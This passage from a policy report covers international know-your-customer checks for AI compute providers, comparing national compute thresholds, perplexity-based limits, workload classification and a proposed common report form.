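Singapore has come closest to a system that could include a customer check. In October 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The law applies to data centres with at least 3 megawatts of critical computing load (CNA, 2026, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*). If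 the example cluster's 10,000 chips each drew 700 watts, as many recent AI chips do, they would use 7 megawatts before counting other equipment, so the building housing them would need a licence.

The law has a different purpose, however. *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* (Zaidi, 2026) gives the goal as preventing disruptions like a 2023 outage that hit banking, payments and cash machines. The new requirements also cover cloud providers. Singapore could probably add customer verification to the licence conditions faster than a country that first had to create a regulator, though Singapore might need to amend the law.

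Malaysia has gone further in practice, though on a weaker legal basis. On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List. The same day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a notice advising all data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms. Two of them, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, are Malaysian. Malaysia was accepting an American decision about named companies, which is much narrower than accepting another country's customer checks. Nothing suggests that the United States would act on a Malaysian list in the same way.

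The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which sends the notice, exists mainly to attract investment. It knows the operators well, but a foreign government might doubt that it would press a major investor to name the people behind a holding company. For other countries to accept its customer checks, Malaysia would need a supervisor with the power to inspect customer files and punish providers that failed to keep them.

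The other countries would need much the same. Their laws would have to require providers to verify large customers, including domestic ones, and allow providers to send a customer's file to a provider abroad within the limits of data-protection law. A supervisor would have to test the checks. The EU could in principle meet these requirements once for all its members, so Japan would not have to assess Ireland and 26 other countries separately. But national authorities might still do much of the daily supervision, and unless they applied the same standard, customers could seek their first check in whichever member state was easiest and then use it everywhere.

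### Why allied governments hesitate

Malaysia has the most obvious economic reason for caution. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project told the newspaper that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia might never appear because of the new US rules. His estimate is not backed by official figures, but bankers similarly said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

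Those losses come from restrictions on Chinese customers, and a check that only identified customers would cost far less. Investors may doubt that identifying customers can be kept separate from restricting them, since a government that knows who rents each cluster can be asked to remove some of them. Johari himself argued that the US rules would give investors clear direction, and lenders seem to want that. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that funders had become more selective, and that projects with no clear way to comply with US rules could struggle to raise money. A trusted customer check might help those projects if Washington accepted it.

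In Europe the concern is more about who receives the information. When the Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule in 2024, three American companies held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, warned that allied governments might resist a rule that gave the US government details of their companies' training runs and let it order a provider to cut off a customer. A group of French experts told President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo acknowledge that commercial interest may have played a part, because the French developer Mistral AI had influence with Macron, but the concerns could still be valid.

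American officials answered that the rule would at first affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That limits the burden on business but does little to address concerns about sovereignty, since those are the companies allied governments most want to protect. Heim and colleagues add that provider oversight could make it harder for American cloud providers to sell to foreign public bodies. A defence ministry that rents compute from Microsoft might well look for another supplier if a foreign regulator could ask what the ministry was training.

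Allies also fear that a common check would make their regulators enforce US policy towards China. The Netherlands and Japan had this experience with chipmaking equipment. Allison and Triolo describe how, after Washington imposed its own controls in 2022 and pressed the two countries to follow, they worried about broken contracts, Chinese retaliation and the withdrawal of engineers who serviced the machines. The US remote-access rule is unlikely to have eased allies' fears. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to circumvent US restrictions. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many transactions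 with companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian-owned data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that a nearby American-owned competitor can import without one.

Singapore is reluctant but has not refused to cooperate. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the government's statement that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. In return, the government wants legitimate businesses to have "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, as digital minister Josephine Teo calls it. Teo also favours starting with a "coalition of the willing" on AI risks and told Ng about talks with Norway and Finland on practical steps such as reporting safety incidents.

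The United States has offered something like this exchange before. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 high-end chips over a set period and doubled the quota for a government that gave certain assurances. Allies and industry protested, and the Commerce Department has formally rescinded most of the rule. Much of the objection was to the quota, and the exchange could work without one. A country that supervised customer checks well could receive chips with fewer licences, which would give Malaysia or Singapore a commercial reason to set up the supervisor it lacks.

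A better offer for Europe might be to keep sensitive information in the developer's home country. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected details under agreed criteria, while American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had reported. The Dublin company would report to the Irish government, and the provider in Virginia would see a confirmation without the details of the training run. The US government would have to trust Ireland to decide what to pass on. The provider would still need the ownership file, because a company trying to hide a Chinese parent from the Americans could hide it from the Irish government too.

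## Setting one threshold for many countries

In the earlier example, a company registered in Dublin rents 10,000 chips in Osaka, enough for a training run of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is about three times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on a developer, but less than a third of the threshold in California's and South Korea's laws. If countries based their rules for compute providers on these different thresholds, a developer could rent chips wherever its run fell below the local one.

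### The numbers in national laws

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). They use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data. The Commission revised the lower figure after a consultation because its examples of smaller models had come from academic groups and non-profits that the law was not meant to cover.

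Most other laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) already called that number a standard for extra scrutiny. The table shows who has to report under each rule.

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | What and when | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | A notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will | European Commission |
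| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Developer | Technical documents, on request | The Commission's AI Office |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Developer | Training plans, security measures and test results, on a continuing basis | Commerce Department |
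| The same order, foreign customers of cloud companies | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Compute provider | A report when a foreign customer trains such a model | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; large developers also send summaries of some risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services |
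| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developer | Safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other conditions | Developer | Results of its risk assessment and safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT |

China has no threshold figure to compare. Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie scrutiny to compute, but the best-known draft is an unofficial proposal by legal scholars, and it doesn't specify how much compute would trigger scrutiny.

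Only one rule in the table puts the duty on the compute provider, and it never took effect. In EU law, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the company that supplies the compute.

### Same number, different duties

The revoked US order, South Korea, California and New York all use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only the revoked order would have let an official compile a list of large training runs in progress. Under that order, a developer would have told the Commerce Department about a run above the threshold while still planning it. In South Korea, the developer sends the ministry the results of its safety work. California requires the developer to publish a report when it releases the model and, if its revenue is above $500 million, to send the state summaries of some risk assessments, but the developer doesn't have to announce the run itself.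 New York's incident rule requires a report only after an incident.

Among the laws in force, the EU's notice comes closest to such a list. A developer must notify the European Commission, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then decides. If the developer doesn't notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative once it becomes aware of it, under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The Act doesn't specify how the Commission would find out, and a report from a compute provider would be one way.

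Laws also differ in what they count. California adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. The EU also counts cumulative compute, but a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a second company could use another 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold, without reaching that third. Where the original figure is unknown, the modifier can use a third of the legal threshold instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²⁵ for systemic-risk models. The same modification would exceed that limit, so the second company would normally be responsible as the developer of a new model.

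The interim terms in the row for American cloud companies had a different gap. A provider had to report a foreign customer's run only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used model from 2022, at their usual 16-bit training speed. A customer can do 10²⁶ operations in three months on about a third as many chips, and the provider would not have had to report that run.

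Some conditions in these laws make sense only for a developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose. The developer knows what the model does, but a cloud company that bills for chips by the hour may not. A common threshold for compute providers would therefore have to count operations regardless of the model's purpose and leave the exceptions to the government that receives the report.

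### From operations to chips

For providers to apply a threshold in FLOP, they have to translate it into something they sell. The formula from the first section does this, once they assume a figure for utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, one chip yields:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

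Dividing each threshold by this amount gives the number of chips. The rental costs below assume a price of $2 per chip per hour, chosen only to show the scale.

| Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 33 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | $140 million |

Proposals for international treaties mostly use lower thresholds than national laws do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found figures of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in four of them, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, also sets limits far below those in national law. A single H100 could reach the lowest of the four, from Miotti and Wasil, in 29 days for about $1,400. A limit that low would cover university laboratories and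 hobbyists, and the full ownership check described earlier would cost more than the compute. Another proposal, by Bilge, would ban training runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Dublin company's run in Osaka would be illegal.

The chip counts depend heavily on utilisation, which the provider has to guess. At 30 per cent, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 4,330 chips, and at 50 per cent about 2,600. Two honest providers could therefore disagree about whether to report the same order. A common rule could avoid this by fixing the utilisation that all providers must assume, or by stating the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip. For the H100, 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation is about 7 million chip-hours, which a provider can check against its billing records.

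Governments may be able to agree on when a provider reports without agreeing on when a developer's duties start. If providers everywhere reported runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU would learn of the runs its law covers, and South Korea could set aside those below 10²⁶. Providers would have to check more customers, since a $14 million order would trigger a check instead of a $140 million one. This threshold would still miss the run split among four providers in the earlier example. A threshold of 10²⁴ would catch it, but many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI can afford a $1.4 million order.

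### Why the US access limit is so much lower

The US remote-access rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP for companies based in China and certain other countries. TPP is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence for a cluster that, even after a year at that utilisation, would not produce a model reportable under any of the rules set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

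These figures understate the gap because the limit is an aggregate. Morrison Foerster note that it applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share resources as a unified whole, and that operators may need to add up the compute serving all such customers. Ten unrelated Chinese companies with 80 chips each could together exceed it.

A training threshold in FLOP measures total work, so a customer can stay below it by stopping early. An access limit in TPP measures capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer who rents 700 chips for three years stays below the access limit but does more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work. One who rents 5,000 chips for two weeks far exceeds the access limit but does only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider that served customers from many countries would have to track both numbers, and a common standard could not replace one with the other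 without changing whom it covers.

### How a threshold ages

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways, one that calls for lowering it and one that calls for raising it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by half every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a government worried about that capability would want a lower threshold. Developers also build larger clusters, so more of them cross any fixed threshold, and a government that wants to watch only the frontier would raise it. Belfield describes 10²⁶ as a threshold meant to rise so that it affects only a few systems, whereas the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review call for revisions because better algorithms reduce the compute required. Countries that agree on 10²⁵ this year could therefore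 disagree next year about whether to raise or lower it.

Developers also now get much of a model's improvement after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A threshold can account for this by counting the compute used in every stage, as California's does. Counting every stage is harder for a compute provider, which may see pre-training in March and reinforcement learning in September as separate jobs, or may host only one of them.

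A finished model can also do more if its owner uses more compute to run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute when it runs. The threshold rules Ansari compares, those of the EU, the revoked US order and Britain's non-binding approach, place no duties on inference.

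Distillation is perhaps the hardest to count. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one and so benefits from compute that somebody else has already used. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning as weaknesses of the EU threshold six months before the duties for general-purpose models applied. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. A compute provider would struggle to apply this test because it would have to know where the customer's training data came from.

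These developments weaken the threshold more as a measure of danger than as a way to decide whom to question. Training a new frontier model still takes a very large cluster. Ansari accepts that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening, and Goemans and colleagues want to keep model-level rules and add other kinds of oversight. A capacity limit like the American one has the advantage of covering inference too, since it applies whether the customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one.

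### Who would change the number

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block but not rewrite. This ought to be fairly quick, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, two years after the Act entered into force.

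American rules differ on who can change the threshold. Executive Order 14110 left it to the Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left it to a state agency. Under SB 53, California's technology department can recommend changes each year, but the legislature decides whether to make them. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think a revision might be necessary every couple of months.

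Revising the threshold every two months would keep it current, but a large run can last longer than that, and the developer has to reserve chips well before it starts. The rule would therefore need to apply the threshold in force on the day each run began. Annual meetings are easier to plan around, but if every government has to agree, any one of them can keep an old threshold in place by refusing. A technical committee could instead propose a threshold each year that took effect automatically unless a set share of members objected, much as a delegated act does in the EU.

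Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest recent training run, such as a tenth of the largest run reported in the previous year. If that run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, providers would report everything above 5 × 10²⁵, or about 16,000 H100s for 90 days. Countries would not have to negotiate the number, but it would depend on the largest developers reporting honestly, and it would be too low if the largest run were kept secret. The threshold would also tend to rise, so runs that reproduce last year's frontier capabilities would gradually fall below it just as more developers became able to do them.

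In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This works for developers, because a regulator can contact them about a particular model. But a compute provider has to know whether an order is reportable before accepting it, so it can't wait for someone to assess the trained model.

### Perplexity instead of compute

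In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. An evaluator feeds the model a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, which engineers also call the pre-training loss, is the average over all N tokens:

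log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

A lower score is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to at least 45 per cent.

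Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

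There may not be much time to settle those points. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between roughly 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from a model at 0.80 to one at 0.70 in about eight months.

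Using perplexity solves one problem with counting FLOP. If a developer finds a better algorithm and trains an equally good predictor with half the compute, the FLOP count falls by half but the perplexity stays the same. A perplexity limit would therefore not need lowering because of better algorithms.

Log-perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.77. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third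 party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text.

They worry more about cheating. A company could train an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit on how low perplexity can go. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler versions might require reading the company's training code and data. They also expect companies under a limit to keep developing better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump suddenly if the limit were relaxed or the methods leaked. They still support the proposal as a start that companies could tighten later.

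Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the reply, such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also find better ways to train models in the meantime.

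Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss, using models whose developers publish the trained files. Among those that reason at length, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a perplexity limit could at best cut the pace of progress roughly in half.

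A compute provider can estimate a training run's FLOP from its own billing records, even before a reserved run begins. But it can't calculate perplexity without the customer's model, and the final score isn't available until pre-training ends. A government could still use both measures. When a provider reports a run based on its FLOP, the government could ask the developer for the model's perplexity on a shared test. Someone with access to the unreleased model would have to run that test, and the developer may trust only its home government with that access.

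## What a provider can see and report about a training run

A cloud company knows which customer is renting 10,000 of its chips and for how many hours, but it normally can't see what the customer's software is doing with them. Its report on a training run therefore has to rely on its own records and on what the customer tells it.

Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider has into five kinds, based partly on conversations and on the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies. In the table, a node is one computer in the cluster and may hold several AI chips.

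| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers collect it now? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level signals | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, by changing how the job runs |
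| Node-level signals | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | To some extent, by changing how the job runs |
| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | The provider normally has nothing to check |

Billing records are the most reliable because the provider creates them and its income depends on them. A customer can't lower the recorded chip-hours without using less compute. Customer details are the easiest to fake, so a report is reliable only if the provider has checked the customer's identity well.

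Whether a provider can see node-level signals depends on the rental contract. Providers usually run their own software beneath the customer's, which lets them see how hard each chip is working. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine and the provider controls only the network. Very large customers may well prefer bare metal, so a common rule shouldn't depend on node-level signals.

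Some newer chips have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the code or data. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for commercial use (Heim et al.).

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer has used. In the simplest method, the provider applies the formula from the first section to its billing records and assumes a utilisation rate.

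The Dublin company's 10,000 chips in Osaka would perform between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. Even at 100 per cent, which no real job reaches, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can therefore be confident that the order is large enough for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP but too small for one above 10²⁶.

The result also depends on the peak speed assumed for the chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the H100's usual 16-bit speed, the formula gives about 38,000 chips for the same run. An H100 can also do roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that assumed 16-bit training when the run used 8-bit numbers could report half the true figure. A common standard would have to set the peak speed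 for each chip and number format as well as the utilisation.

A provider with access to the nodes can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Counters on AI chips record how many instructions the chips have carried out. The flow of data to and from a chip's memory gives a second estimate of the work done, and power use gives a third, though power use is not exactly proportional to the work and must be calibrated for each type of chip.

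Linking a customer's total compute use to a particular job is harder. A customer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have trained one large model, trained ten smaller ones, or answered questions from millions of users. Because the total is an upper limit on any single run with that provider, compute accounting works much better for ruling out large runs by customers with low totals than for showing what other customers did.

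### Workload classification

For the remaining customers, a provider can try workload classification, which means inferring the type of job from technical signals. The crudest version uses only what the customer ordered. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network is more likely than others to be training a large model.

Heim and colleagues describe a fuller procedure. The provider lists the few types of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model. It runs or simulates known jobs on each type, records the signals, and uses them to write rules or train a classifier. When a customer rents one of these clusters, the provider asks what the job is and compares the answer with the classifier's result. It investigates when the two differ or the classifier's result is uncertain.

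In a large pre-training run, the chips should work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Inference for a public service would presumably involve much more outside traffic, and its load would vary with the number of users. Heim and colleagues call it "likely feasible" to classify large-scale pre-training and inference workloads. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise, since the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does in inference.

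Heim and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from research computers. Researchers at MIT published technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on their Supercloud system, and classifiers trained on these data reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial provider would do as well, because the researchers in most such studies ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types and sizes of hardware and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They also think that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

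Rahman and Tajdari later tested newer chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. On ordinary jobs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, detecting 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the rest. When they trained a classifier on one data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy was generally lower, though still above 90 per cent, so providers would need fresh recordings for each new generation of chips.

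In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and neither experiment involved a cluster of thousands. Customers can also make detection harder by disguising a job, though this usually slows the job down.

### Why a good classifier still raises false alarms

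Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten of them are reportable training runs. If the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it finds nine or ten of the reportable runs but also flags about 50 of the other 990 jobs. Roughly five out of six flags would be false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari's error rates improve this only moderately. Their classifier would find nearly all ten runs but wrongly flag about 30 other jobs, so only 25 per cent of its flags would be correct. In their experiment, 97 per cent of flags were correct, but roughly half the data came from training. The 25 per cent is an overestimate, because it assumes that none of the other 990 jobs is training. In practice, many would be smaller training jobs, which the classifier would correctly flag as training but which nobody needs to report.

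Compute accounting removes most of these false alarms. If billing records show that 900 of the 990 non-reportable jobs were too small to reach the threshold, the classifier has to examine only 100 jobs, including the ten reportable ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, it would wrongly flag about three. The provider could then contact the 13 or so flagged customers before reporting anyone. It might do better to ask all 100 customers what they are doing and use the classifier only to check their answers.

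*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to check whether a chip is running the work that was declared. The method records the chip's current during the declared work and raises an alarm when the current no longer matches. On one Nvidia H200 running a small model, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a provider would have to combine readings from the whole cluster before acting on them.

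### Warnings before the threshold

Cloud companies already have software that could issue the warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold for customers who start small and add chips later. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that customers can set a budget and receive emails, by default when they have spent 50, 90 and 100 per cent of it. They can also ask for an alert when their spending is forecast to exceed the budget. A provider could count FLOP in much the same way and send the alerts to its compliance staff.

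A FLOP count would need different settings from a Google Cloud budget. By default, the budget resets every month, but a FLOP count would have to continue for as long as a training run might last. A budget also covers at most one billing account. The FLOP count would have to combine all of a verified customer's accounts, and probably its subsidiaries' accounts. Otherwise, the customer could avoid the warnings by opening a second account.

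Warnings at fixed percentages of the threshold can give very little notice if a customer expands quickly. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer starts with 2,000 chips like those in Osaka. The customer reaches 50 per cent after about 72 days. If it then expands to 20,000 chips, it reaches the threshold a week later, less than three days after the 80 per cent warning. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the total. In this case, the provider should start the full customer check when the customer orders the 18,000 additional chips.

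At the 50 per cent warning, the provider could ask for ownership documents and the purpose of the work. At 80 per cent, it could prepare the report and warn the customer about the coming cut-off. A customer whose total came from many small jobs could provide evidence of this and avoid being reported for a training run that never took place.

### A common report form

The January 2024 US proposal for cloud companies has the most detailed list of what a provider would report. In the text published by AGORA, a provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" that a foreign customer could be training a covered model, a rule that is difficult to apply for a company that can't see the model. BSA, a software industry group, suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer used a defined amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which a provider could check from its billing records.

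The form below keeps most of the American fields and adds some that other countries would need.

| Field | Who would supply it | In the 2024 US proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, beneficial owners and ultimate parent | Provider, from the customer check | Yes, except the parent company |
| Final user, if the customer is a reseller | Reseller | Yes, through the reseller's own report |
| Data centres used | Provider | No |
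| Chip type, number of chips and chip-hours | Provider, from billing records | Chip type only |
| Estimated FLOP, with the assumptions used | Provider | The estimate only |
| Expected start and end dates | Provider, from the contract or the customer | Yes |
| Purpose, and whether technical signals fit it | Customer, then provider | No |
| Compute already used on the same model elsewhere | Customer | No |
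| Security of the trained model, and serious breaches in the past four years | Customer | Yes |

The form should separate the provider's measurements from the customer's statements. The 2024 proposal would have required whoever filed the report to certify all of it as "true, correct, and complete". A provider can certify chip-hours, but it cannot know whether a customer has hidden a theft of the customer's models. The provider could certify its own records and have the customer sign the rest.

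Under the proposal, the provider had to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Resellers had 15 days to report to the American provider, which then had to file within 30 days of the transaction. Those deadlines are too late for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer with 20,000 of the example chips could finish a run of that size in 14.5 days, before the report was due. A common rule would need to require one report before the run starts and another, with the actual chip-hours, when it ends. The proposal also gave the provider 15 days to file a correction after learning of a mistake, which seems reasonable.

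### Developers that own their clusters

If a developer owns its cluster, no separate company keeps billing records or has a reason to question the developer's reports. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own products. Heim and colleagues have a similar concern about developers with close financial ties to their providers, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic had with Amazon at the time of their paper. Both companies profit from fast progress, so they may be tempted to agree on a false report.

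The simplest approach is to make owners report on themselves, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed in September 2024. Companies would have had to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring, developing or possessing a sufficiently large computing cluster. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* explains that reports were to be quarterly and include activities planned for the next six months. The proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, but Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* points out that it did not mention subsidiaries. An American developer might therefore have avoided reporting a cluster by having a foreign subsidiary own it. There is no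 sign of a final rule since President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal.

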